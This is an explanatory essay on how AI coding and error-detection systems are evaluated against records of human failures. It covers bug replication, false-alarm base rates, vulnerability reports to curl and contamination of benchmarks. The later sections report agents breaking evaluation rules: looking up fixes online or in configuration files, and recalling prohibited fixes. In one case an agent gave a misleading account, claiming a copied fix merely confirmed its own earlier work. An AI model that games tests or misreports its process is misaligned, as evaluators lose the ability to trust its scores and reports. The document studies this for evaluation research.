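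A failure-conditioned task set is more one-sided than this. Tasks that a person and an AI both get wrong add equally to their error counts, so who makes fewer errors depends only on the tasks that one gets right and the other gets wrong. In the example where b is 1%, the AI is right and the person wrong on 80 tasks, and the AI is wrong and the person right on 996. Medical researchers who use an accurate method to recheck every disagreement between two tests can learn which test is right more often. A test maker who collects only human failures can't make the same comparison, because the collection includes the 80 tasks that favor the AI but leaves out all 996 that favor people.

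The FDA says that researchers measuring a new test's accuracy must also recheck at least some of the patients on whom the two tests agree. Someone building an AI evaluation could similarly add a random sample of tasks that people got right. Showing that an AI system is better than people could take a very large sample. The AI would have to complete about 3,700 of these tasks without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that b is below 0.08%. Showing that it is worse could take far fewer tasks. If b were really 0.08%, the chance of seeing three or more mistakes in 300 tasks would be only about 0.2%, so three mistakes would be strong evidence that b is higher.

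Grading these additional tasks would be difficult, because developers have no reason to write a test for a flaw they never introduced.

### What the score can still show

A task set built from past human failures can show whether an AI system repeats a particular human error. For example, where the developer had failed to check input properly, every Copilot suggestion that matched either the flaw or the fix matched the flaw. Copilot produced the fix more often than the flaw where the developer had used a pointer, a reference to a location in memory, without checking that it pointed to anything. There were few cases of each type, but results like these can help a team decide which of the AI's suggestions to review most carefully.

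The score also limits how much better than people the AI could be. The ratio of its error rate to people's can't be lower than a, because b can't be less than zero. An AI system that repeats 80% of human errors can therefore reduce the number of errors by at most 20%, even if it never makes a mistake where people succeed. This assumes that the failures in the test are typical of all human failures, including unrecorded ones.

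Test makers can also give two AI systems the same tasks to see which one repeats fewer of the recorded errors. The system that repeats fewer may still make more mistakes overall. Suppose one system fails 60% of the tasks that people got wrong and 1% of those they got right, while another fails 80% and 0.5%. The first system scores better on the test, but if people get 0.4% of all tasks wrong (p = 0.4%), it makes 1,236 mistakes in 100,000 tasks and the second makes 818.

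## Whether AI systems fail where people fail

A test built from human failures reveals an AI system's weak points only to the extent that the system fails on the same tasks as people. Suppose people and an AI system each fail 400 of the same 100,000 tasks. If their failures are unrelated, they will probably share only one or two, and a test made from the 400 human failures will miss nearly all of the AI's.

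### Measuring overlap beyond chance

Counting shared failures isn't enough, because two systems that fail often will share many failures by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) corrects for this with a measure called error consistency, which uses a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa (κ):

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of tasks that a person and an AI system both get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their failures were unrelated.

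Suppose a person and an AI system each fail 100 out of 1,000 tasks. By chance, both would succeed on 81% of tasks (0.9 × 0.9) and both would fail on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 82%.

| Tasks that both fail | Observed agreement | κ | Share of the AI's failures found among the human failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 0 | 10% |
| 55 | 91% | 0.5 | 55% |
| 100 | 100% | 1 | 100% |

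Researchers can't calculate κ using only tasks that people failed, because they also need the AI's results on tasks that people got right. In the earlier two-by-two table, human and AI failures overlap beyond chance only if a is higher than b.

κ is also limited because it considers only whether each answer was correct, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If a developer's password check leaks usernames and an AI system's version crashes, κ counts the two failures as the same.

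Vision researchers have used κ to compare people with image-recognition models. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45, so the failures overlap more than expected by chance but are far from identical. People also differ from one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ between pairs of human observers averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A recorded failure usually comes from one person, so it may be an imperfect guide even to where other people fail.

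### Models that repeat known bugs

Coding studies have mostly tested the narrower question of whether a model writes the same bug as the original developer. Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, took 16,899 single-statement bugs from Java projects, such as using the wrong variable. They gave models the code before each bug and let them continue it.

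The largest version of Codex, the OpenAI model then behind Copilot, wrote the known bug in 4,452 completions and the known fix in 2,267 (13.4%), a ratio of about two to one. The other 10,180 completions matched neither. The researchers examined a sample of these by hand and judged about 90% to be wrong. The study included no ordinary code for comparison, so it can't show whether Codex did worse where developers had made mistakes than elsewhere.

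Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, added that comparison. They used 546 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real defects in Java software, that developers had fixed by changing existing lines. They gave seven models the code before each faulty line and had them write the next line. The models also completed 546 ordinary lines with similar structure, taken from the same files where possible.

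GPT-4 wrote exactly the right line for 12.27% of the bug-prone cases and 29.85% of the ordinary ones. The other six models also did worse on the bug-prone cases. This is evidence of overlap between human and AI failures, although the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Guo and colleagues also counted near matches. They could not run single lines of code, so they classified each completion by how closely its text resembled the bug or the fix. Ten volunteers agreed with this method in 84% of 300 judgments. Across the seven models, about as many completions resembled the bug as the fix.

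The paper reports that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, but its results table gives 415 out of 1,043, or 39.8%. The share ranged from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o.

Part of the gap between bug-prone and ordinary lines could come from memory. A bug-prone line has at least two published versions, the bug and the fix, while an ordinary line may have only one. A model that recalls published code could reproduce the bug instead of the fix, which would lower its score even if the line were no harder to write. GPT-4o reproduced one of the two versions exactly in 55.5% of the bug-prone cases, but reproduced only 33.5% of the ordinary lines. Its lower accuracy on bug-prone lines therefore doesn't show that those lines were harder for it to write.

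### Shared difficulty or copying

The agent that rewrote Django's password check made the same timing mistake as the original developers. It may have overlooked the problem for the same reason they did, since nothing in the task draws attention to timing. Or it may have learned the flawed function from Django's code, which was public for years.

These explanations have different consequences. If people and AI systems find the same tasks difficult, past human failures are a useful guide to how AI will do on new work. If a model is copying published bugs, the overlap may be limited to code that resembles its training data, and developers of AI could reduce it by cleaning that data. (A model may also remember the published fix, which would hide a difficulty it shares with people.)

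Guo and colleagues found some evidence that models copy bugs from their training data. They repeated their experiment with faults from October 2021 to September 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen in training. GPT-4o wrote buggy lines about as often as before, in 30% of completions compared with 34%. But the share of completions that repeated the historical bug exactly fell from 27.8% to 6.2%. This suggests that much of the exact repetition came from training data, while the tendency to write something close to the bug did not. The two sets of faults may also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not conclusive.

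In the study of simple bugs, developers had originally taken a median of 265 commits to fix the bugs that Codex repeated, compared with 106 for those where Codex wrote the fix. The repeated bugs may have been harder for everyone to notice. They may also have had more time to spread into other projects and training data, because they stayed in the original project longer.

Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tried to separate the explanations by searching a public collection of training data for the same simple bugs. They sorted the bugs by whether the collection contained the buggy version, the fixed version, both or neither, and tested small models trained largely on that collection. They found neither version for 67% of the bugs.

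The models still wrote the bugs far more often than the fixes. Training on a bug made them substantially more likely to write it, while training on the fix helped only slightly. Copying therefore seems to explain some of the overlap, but not all of it. However, the lookup searched for nearly exact passages, so it would have missed different code with the same faulty pattern. The bugs that appeared in the training data may also have been easier to make. And by some measures, the models assigned higher probability to the fixed code even when only the bug was in their training data.

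A randomized experiment would give a clearer answer. Before training a model, researchers could choose 1,000 known bugs and remove every copy of a random half of them from the training data, along with all the fixes. They would then ask the model to write the code for all 1,000, as well as similar code that developers had got right. Suppose it failed on:

- 30% of the tasks whose bugs it had seen
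- 20% of the tasks whose bugs it had not seen
- 5% of the tasks that developers had got right

The model would fail 25 percentage points more often on bugs it had seen than on code that developers got right. Copying would account for 10 of those points, and the other 15 would be evidence of shared difficulty. Repeating this with the largest models would be very expensive, but researchers could do it with small ones. Using only bugs that developers introduced after the model's training data was collected would be cheaper.

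### Copying from the surrounding code

Even a model with no memory of a bug can copy one from the project it is working on. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* with five recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They chose 20 places in C and C++ projects where developers had introduced memory errors. They then deleted the code in those places and asked agents to write it again. Each project had two versions that differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was mostly secure or mostly insecure.

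GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code that compiled and avoided the historical flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure, but in only 42% when it was insecure. The gap averaged 35 percentage points across the five models, and the smallest was 25. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers asked three of the agents to review their own flawed solutions, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. When asked separately to explain their choices, they cited similarly flawed code elsewhere in the project about 76% of the time. These explanations may not accurately describe how the models reached their answers, but they fit the results of the main experiment.

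The original developers may also have copied from nearby code. If so, the overlap is real and could recur in new projects, but it depends on the quality of the surrounding code, so an agent that repeats a human mistake in one project might avoid it in a cleaner one. Good nearby code doesn't always prevent the mistake, however. Django already had a precaution against revealing unknown usernames through timing, and the agent still left the timing gap for accounts with no usable password.

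This experiment doesn't measure whether AI and human failures overlap more than chance would predict, because every task came from a human failure. Its results may also overstate how much surrounding code generally matters, because Sun and colleagues needed flaws with similar code elsewhere in the project, and an automated search found such code for only 253 of 804 candidates.

### Different kinds of mistakes

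Some evidence suggests that records of human mistakes are a poor guide to the kinds an AI system will make. SecureVibeBench returns agents to the point where a developer introduced a flaw. In 46.7% of its tasks, the flaw is a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory it reserved while running. Agents repeated this flaw in only about 10% of their attempts at these tasks. Copying data without checking that it fits accounts for 6.7% of tasks, but agents repeated that flaw in 33% of attempts.

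How often a flaw appears in the human record therefore did not indicate how likely agents were to repeat it. The second figure is imprecise, though, because it comes from only about seven tasks. The agents also produced more heap overflows in total because they had seven times as many opportunities.

Chen and colleagues also found that the scanner's warnings about new flaws in the agents' code covered 16 types, compared with 11 in the original tasks. About half of the warnings they checked by hand were false alarms, which weakens this evidence. The two counts also come from different methods. The original flaws came from fuzzing, which tends to find memory errors. One of the new types was sending sensitive information without encryption, which fuzzing would normally miss even if people did it often. Some of the developers' own changes also set off the scanner. When the researchers ignored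 warnings that also applied to the developer's version, the share of solutions that failed only because of a warning fell from 4.9% to 2.6%.

A fairer comparison applies the same tools to human and AI code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 pairs of functions. In each pair, a person wrote one function and an AI model wrote the other from the first function's description. The human code had more of the problems typical of old, much-edited projects, while the AI code had more faults that were simple and repetitive, such as inputs the function never used.

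In Python and Java, the AI models' code had more security warnings than human code, and more severe ones. In C, it had fewer severe warnings about memory errors. A test built from human memory errors in C might therefore focus on errors that AI systems make less often than people. But the AI functions were only about half as long as the human ones, which left fewer opportunities for such errors, and most of the study used older models.

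AI products also differ from one another. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared code changes that agents and people proposed to real projects. Passwords or keys appeared to be written directly into the code in 3.3% of changes by Claude Code, 2.2% of those by people and 0.5% of those by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A single estimate of how closely AI mistakes resemble human ones could be wrong for any particular product.

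People and AI systems also notice different bugs. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took the January 2025 versions of 20 software projects and identified 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They asked agents based on ten models to find bugs in those versions. The best agent found 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers had fixed.

The agents did find many other bugs, and most of those the researchers checked were real. But the mix of bugs differed from what the maintainers had fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing code for a type of input the program was supposed to handle made up 7.7% of the findings and 18.0% of the fixes.

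The agents' findings overlapped with each other much more than with the maintainers'. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times and compared its findings with those of other models. If all nine runs found one of the maintainers' bugs, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too. If none did, the chance was 5%. These results concern finding bugs rather than writing them, but they suggest that one AI model's failures may predict another's better than human failures do.

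### Failures without human precedent

Some AI failures would not appear in any collection of human mistakes. Coding models sometimes invent a plausible name for a software package and write code that tries to load it. An attacker can publish malicious code under that name, which then runs on the computer of anyone who follows the model's suggestion. Improta and colleagues mention invented libraries as an example of an error that developers may not be prepared to notice when they review AI code.

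People do mistype package names, and attackers exploit that too. But a developer is unlikely to invent a package and write code that depends on it. If one did, the program would normally fail at once, and the developer would fix it before saving the change to the project's history. A redo task might not reveal the danger either. In a closed test environment, the invented package would be missing, so the code would fail its functional tests and be scored as broken, with no record that it could have let an attacker in.

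AI agents can also cause harm while carrying out a task, even if the finished work is sound. For example, an agent with internet access might change something on an outside website without permission.

People also sometimes exceed their permissions at work, but a collection of security fixes records flaws in code, not what the developer did while writing it. An agent that rewrites a password check in a closed environment has no outside website to interfere with. It could pass every such task and still exceed its permissions when it has internet access. To cover these failures, test makers need to observe AI systems at work and build tasks from what goes wrong. Those tasks would still cover only the failures that someone noticed and reported.

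## Base rates and false alarms when AI looks for errors

People also use AI to look for errors in finished work, and detection tasks test this ability. If a detection test contains only recorded failures, a program that answers "error" every time without reading anything scores 100%. The score doesn't measure how often the AI objects to sound work.

### Sensitivity, false alarms and predictive value

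A detector's sensitivity is the share of faulty cases it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases it flags. Its positive predictive value is the share of its alarms that point to real errors. Computer scientists usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision."

The positive predictive value depends on the other two rates and on the base rate of errors. Bayes' formula combines them:

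positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

The numerator is the share of all cases that are faulty and flagged, and the denominator is the share of all cases that are flagged, rightly or wrongly. The table applies the formula to a detector that examines 100,000 cases with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

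| Base rate | Faulty cases | Errors caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94.1% |
| 5.8% | 5,800 | 4,640 | 4,710 | 49.6% |
| 0.37% | 370 | 296 | 4,982 | 5.6% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |

The detector is the same in every row. On a test where half the work is faulty, 94% of its alarms are right, but if one case in 1,000 contains an error, fewer than 2% are. The middle rows use the rates at which commits introduced known flaws in FFmpeg and in the 66 C and C++ projects, so the same tool could seem fairly reliable to one team and useless to another.

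When errors are rare, catching more of them barely raises the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are actually faulty. With one faulty case in 1,000, a sensitivity of 100% would raise it only from 1.6% to 2.0%. To get it to 50% without changing the sensitivity, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.08%.

*The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare the event is. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such software. For example, if a monitor examines a million events a day and 20 of them belong to a break-in, a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 still produces about 100 false alarms a day. Even if the monitor catches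 all 20 events, only about one alarm in six is real.

A detector with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the last row of the table, reviewers could find 80 of the 100 errors by reading 5,075 cases instead of 100,000. That is worth doing if checking an alarm takes a minute and a missed error could kill someone, but not if checking takes a day and most errors are trivial.

### Errors that are unusually easy or hard to spot

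Bayes' formula gives a useful answer only if the sensitivity and false-alarm rate measured in testing also hold in use. They may not, because some errors are easier to spot than others. For example, a medical test that reliably detects advanced cancer may miss many early tumors, so its measured sensitivity depends on which patients the researchers recruit. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias.

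Recorded errors could be more obvious than typical ones, since someone had to notice them. They could also be more subtle, because authors and reviewers correct many obvious mistakes before a scientific paper appears, and the errors that later lead to its withdrawal are ones they missed. Suppose an AI checker catches 90% of obvious errors and 30% of subtle ones. If a tenth of the errors in withdrawn papers are obvious, it will catch 36% of all errors in those papers. If seven-tenths of the errors in first drafts are obvious, it will catch 72% of all errors in first drafts. A test built from withdrawn papers would then understate the checker's value to someone checking a draft.

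Error-free work also varies in how often it triggers false alarms. According to CyberScoop, AI tools are far more likely to raise false alarms on software written in languages such as C and C++, which allow memory errors that Rust prevents. A false-alarm rate measured on Rust code would therefore underestimate the rate for a C project.

### Questions that reveal the answer

Someone who asks an AI system "What is the security flaw in this function?" reveals that there is one, so the AI only has to choose the most suspicious line. In ordinary use, nobody knows whether the function has a flaw, and the same question encourages the AI to report one even if there is none.

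Suppose a neutral question catches 60% of errors and falsely flags 1% of sound cases, while a leading question catches 80% and falsely flags 5%. On a test made only of real errors, the leading question looks 20 percentage points better. But if one case in 1,000 is faulty, only 1.6% of the leading question's alarms are correct, compared with 5.7% of the neutral question's.

*SecCodePRM* (2026), which concerns finding flaws in unfinished code, uses a more neutral prompt that tells models to decide whether the code "is vulnerable or not." But if a test contains no sound code, a model that tends to answer "vulnerable" will still score higher, even with a neutral prompt.

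The security company Cloudflare has seen this tendency in practice. According to CyberScoop, Bourzikas, who wrote about the company's experience, called it a reasonable bias in a tool for exploring code but "a ruinous one for a triage queue," where people have to examine every report.

### Pairs of flawed and fixed code

Test makers can measure false alarms by adding clean controls, which are cases without the error. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) used such controls in PrimeVul, pairing flawed C and C++ functions with their fixed versions. PrimeVul draws partly on Big-Vul, the source of the cases in the Copilot study. The two functions in a pair share at least 80% of their code (*Learning to Focus*, 2025), so a model can't succeed just by recognizing the style of risky code.

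Scoring the pair as a unit exposes a model that always gives the same answer. *TREAT* (2025) lists the four possible results, and the table shows how they apply to two strategies that require no reading.

| Strategy | Both right | Both called vulnerable | Both called safe | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Toss a coin for each function | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

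The first strategy has a sensitivity of 100% and gets half of the individual functions right, but it gets no pair right.

The PrimeVul researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did no better on the pairs than random guessing. When they trained GPT-3.5 further on a set of functions, three-quarters of which were sound, it did even worse. They concluded that it had learned the proportions in the training data instead of learning to recognize flaws. These results are out of date, since later models have found many previously unknown flaws in real software.

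The pairs have remained in use. TREAT drew 200 of them in 2025 and showed models both versions at once, which probably made the task easier because the differences show where the fix was. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) used all 3,789 pairs in the public set to measure how closely fixed functions still resemble the flawed ones. SecCodePRM extended this kind of testing to code fragments and found that general-purpose models still struggled to balance false alarms against missed flaws. On the SVEN collection, the open model GPT-oss-120B had relatively high precision but caught only a moderate share of the flaws.

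Paired tests also have a spectrum problem, because a function that someone has just repaired looks much like its flawed version, so models may raise more false alarms on it than on ordinary code. The repaired function may also contain another flaw, in which case the alarm is correct and the label is wrong. Pairs are therefore a good test of whether a model can recognize what makes the code unsafe, but a poor way to estimate how many false alarms it would raise across a whole project.

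Estimating the false-alarm rate requires a large random sample of ordinary functions. If a model raises no false alarms on 100 sound functions, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, if the model catches 80% of flaws and one function in 1,000 is flawed, fewer than 3% of its alarms might be correct. TREAT also includes a test on single functions, with almost equal numbers of vulnerable and sound ones. This balance makes scores easier to compare, but predicting the share of correct alarms in use requires calculating it with the real base rate.

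### Errors in published papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a set of 83 papers with 91 known errors, and used it to measure models' precision and recall. The models read every paper eight times, and GPT-4.1 compared the errors each one reported with the known errors. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. That works out to about 19 known errors among roughly 315 reported ones, or nearly four reports per paper.

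o3's true precision could be higher than 6.1%, because GPT-4.1 checked only whether a reported error was on the list. If o3 found a real mistake that nobody had recorded, it counted as a false alarm. In *To Err Is Human*, experts judged the reported mistakes directly and found about 83% of them real, although that study used a different checker and different papers.

SPOT also has no clean papers. If one paper in 50 had an error of this kind, and o3 made as many unmatched reports on every paper as it did in the test, fewer than one report in 700 would point to one of these errors. Some of the others might still be useful corrections, but an editor looking for papers to withdraw would have to sort through them all.

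Newer systems catch more errors. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) used 26 mathematics and computer science papers from SPOT, which contain 29 errors in equations or proofs. Even a single query to a language model caught more than half of them. The paper compares its results with the original 21.1%, but that result came from the full collection, where problems such as duplicated figures are common. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the choice of errors.

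The Google paper also argues that arXiv, a website where researchers post their papers, would have caught more than half of these errors in advance if it had run such a check on every submission. That may be true, but the burden of the check would depend mostly on how many alarms it raised on sound submissions.

### Vulnerability reports in practice

Open-source maintainers have to judge every vulnerability report they receive, so their projects provide evidence from outside the laboratory. The best-documented case is curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Its creator, Stenberg (2025), complained in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 5% of the reports curl had received by early July 2025 were genuine vulnerabilities. He put the share of "AI slop" at about 20%, so many of the other invalid reports may have come from people.

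Three or four people spent at least half an hour on each report. If 5% of reports were valid, the team would spend at least 30 person-hours on reports for every real vulnerability. It stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026.

The reports then improved quickly. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly above the level before AI reports became common. Reports were also arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all involved AI. Better models probably explain part of the change, but ending the payments may also have discouraged people from sending reports they hadn't checked. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports were practically gone.

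Other organizations have had different experiences. Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* describes a three-week period in March when submissions to Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programs, more than quadrupled. Most were false or of low quality. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that 55 vulnerabilities from a single online repository received CVE entries, although AI had invented 54 of them. Test makers who collect tasks from CVE records could include such invented vulnerabilities.

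What counts as a valid report makes an enormous difference. In November 2026, Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11.1% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80.0% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 6.7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2.2% |

The positive predictive value was 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for problems of any kind. The 11% is not directly comparable with the 15% to 16% in April because the curl team had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. The change proposed in the completely wrong report would have created the vulnerability that the report described.

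Anthropic's own figures are higher. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its May progress report on finding flaws in important software, describes 1,752 findings that its model Claude Mythos Preview rated high or critical in severity. Outside security firms had assessed most of them. They judged 90.6% valid, but only 62.4% high or critical.

By November the reported share of valid findings across the program had risen to 94.2%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) questions this figure because Anthropic had marked about 1,650 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The duplicates don't contradict the figure, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the rate includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers decide not to fix. This is a reasonable way to measure whether a model can recognize a flaw, but maintainers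 still spend time reading duplicates that lead to no new repair.

Severity ratings show a similar gap. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

These reports show what share of alarms are right but not how many flaws the AI missed, while a failure-conditioned task set shows the reverse. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reports that a Mythos scan of curl in May 2026 produced five findings, of which the maintainers confirmed one. In his weekly email of June 12, 2026, Stenberg counted 18 vulnerabilities awaiting announcement. The scan had probably missed many of these, although some may have been in newer code. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) reports that engineers at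 the security company Aisle used AI tools to find 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year.

### When a computer can check the alarm

For some errors, false alarms matter little because a computer can easily discard them, as many developers of AI scanners would point out. If an AI system reports that a program will crash, it can write an input that should cause the crash, and a computer can run the program on that input. Suppose such a check confirms 90% of real errors and 0.1% of false alarms. It would reduce the 5,075 alarms in the earlier example to 72 real errors and about five false ones, losing eight real errors. The share of correct alarms would rise from 1.6% to about 94%.

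The check has to be independent of the model's own assessment. Mythos labeled all five of its curl findings "confirmed," but three were false positives. A crash that anyone can reproduce is much better evidence. Stenberg counts the reproducers that AI tools now supply among the main improvements in these tools.

But running a program shows only what happens, not whether it matters. The 45 reports to curl came with reproducers, but 36 described ordinary bugs. To call a bug a vulnerability, someone has to decide what an attacker could plausibly control and what the software promises to protect. Stenberg notes that human reporters find this difficult too.

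Human checking can cost far more than the search. In a talk on *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quoted an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. Scanning a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding. The cost of identifying each real vulnerability would be about $320 if 11% of the findings were real, and more than $2,200 if 1.6% were.

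Someone can check AI findings before they reach maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. A much higher share of the reports that maintainers see then describe real problems, although the total effort includes the filtering.

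Even if a filter removed every false alarm, maintainers would still have to fix the real bugs. By May 2026, they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to them. Many reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes.

Easy verification is less common outside software. A computer can recalculate a total in a scientific paper or compare a fine with the legal maximum, but an expert has to examine each alarm about a diagnosis or an insurance denial. When experts must check the alarms, a detector's usefulness still depends heavily on its false-alarm rate and on how common the errors are.

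## When the model already knows how the failure was fixed

Fixing a mistake usually produces more public writing than getting the work right the first time. When Django's maintainers fixed the password check in July 2024, they published the repaired code, a test that the old code fails and a comment explaining the problem. Security databases added descriptions, and later versions of Django include the fix. When developers write a function safely from the start, nobody publishes an advisory explaining the mistake they avoided.

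Other fields leave similar records, such as outage reviews and appeal judgments. Test makers take their answers from these documents, which can also enter a model's training data or be on websites that an agent can reach during the test. A model may therefore have already seen the answer to any failure that is documented well enough to become a task.

### How a model can get the answer

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, distinguishes training data contamination from solution contamination. Training data contamination means that a model's training data includes material from the test. Solution contamination happens during the test, when an agent gets information that the test maker didn't intend it to have and that it would lack in the real situation. For example, an agent asked to fix an old bug might look up the later fix, which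 a developer facing a new bug couldn't do.

A model may already know the fix from training, and an agent can also find it online or in the test environment. Each of the usual precautions blocks only one of these routes.

| Route | Example | Blocked by cutting off the internet? | Blocked by using failures newer than the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recall | The model writes a fix that it saw in training | No | Yes |
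| Lookup online | The agent finds the published fix on a website | Yes | No |
| Lookup in the test environment | The agent finds a fixed copy of the software among the installed files | No | No |

*Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI searched its old test logs for cases where agents had solved a task by finding the answer online. CAISI found such cases in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of challenges from past hacking competitions, and in 0.1% of logs from SWE-bench Verified, the programming problems mentioned earlier. These figures are minimums, since the search may have missed cases, and they come from models available in 2025 or earlier. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench answer in a configuration file.

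It is harder to prevent a model from remembering a fix it saw in training, and whether this is a fault depends on what the test is for. Developers also use what they remember, and an agent that remembers Django's fix can safely write Django's password check. But if the test is meant to predict performance on next year's features, there will be no published fix to remember. If a model passes 40 of 100 tasks, including 15 it would have failed without remembering the fix, it would pass about 25% of new tasks of the same difficulty.

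### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a description of a real issue and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI selected the problems in 2024 with the help of software engineers. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

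One reason was that models could reproduce fixes from their training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. GPT-5 was given the fix and had 15 turns to draw details out of each model. OpenAI separately checked for prompts that gave too much away. For at least some problems, all three models reproduced the original fix or specific wording from the problem description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced the change that fixed Django's username check.

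This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers in training. It doesn't show how much their scores benefited, because OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, and a model that can recite a fix when questioned may not use it during a test. In at least one case, memory seems to have helped. The hidden tests for a Django problem required a parameter name that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a later version of Django might have added that parameter, and it solved the problem. This was one of 31 problems GPT-5.2 solved that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

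The other reason was faulty problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

- 35.5% had tests that insisted on particular implementation details.
- 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out.
- 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 didn't solve consistently. Faulty problems are more common among a model's failures, as they were in the arithmetic questions that Vendrow and colleagues checked. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500. The true share could be higher, because a model that has memorized the developer's fix can pass a faulty test. If o3 consistently passed a problem this way, the audit would have missed it.

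Faulty tests thus favor models that remember the original fix, since other correct solutions fail. If nobody could solve the 82 problems without knowing the fix, a model with no memory of the fixes could score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which would leave little room for improvement without recall.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, until better ones are available. Under the same questioning, models showed fewer and milder signs of recall on this test, and none reproduced a complete fix.

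### Endor Labs' recheck of SusVibes

SusVibes tasks also come from public projects with published fixes. Endor Labs, which runs the SusVibes leaderboard, sells security tools and advertises one for coding agents on the page that presents the scores, *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The company benefits commercially if agents appear to write insecure code, so it is worth looking closely at how it decides which solutions to reject.

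In spring 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 seemed to have set a new record for secure code. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) describes the review that Endor Labs carried out that June. The instructions had prohibited agents from recovering an existing fix by any method. Across all the pairings of model and agent framework it rechecked, Endor Labs confirmed 182 violations, and in 137 of them (75%) the agent had recalled the fix from its training data. Agents had copied long comments from the original fixes, sometimes with their typos, or had written CVE numbers that appeared nowhere in the request.

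Only six cases involved a fixed copy of the software in the test environment. In one, Opus 4.8 read the fixed copy, wrote that this confirmed a solution it had already worked out, and then reproduced the copy character for character. The log contained no earlier draft of that solution, so an agent's own account is poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

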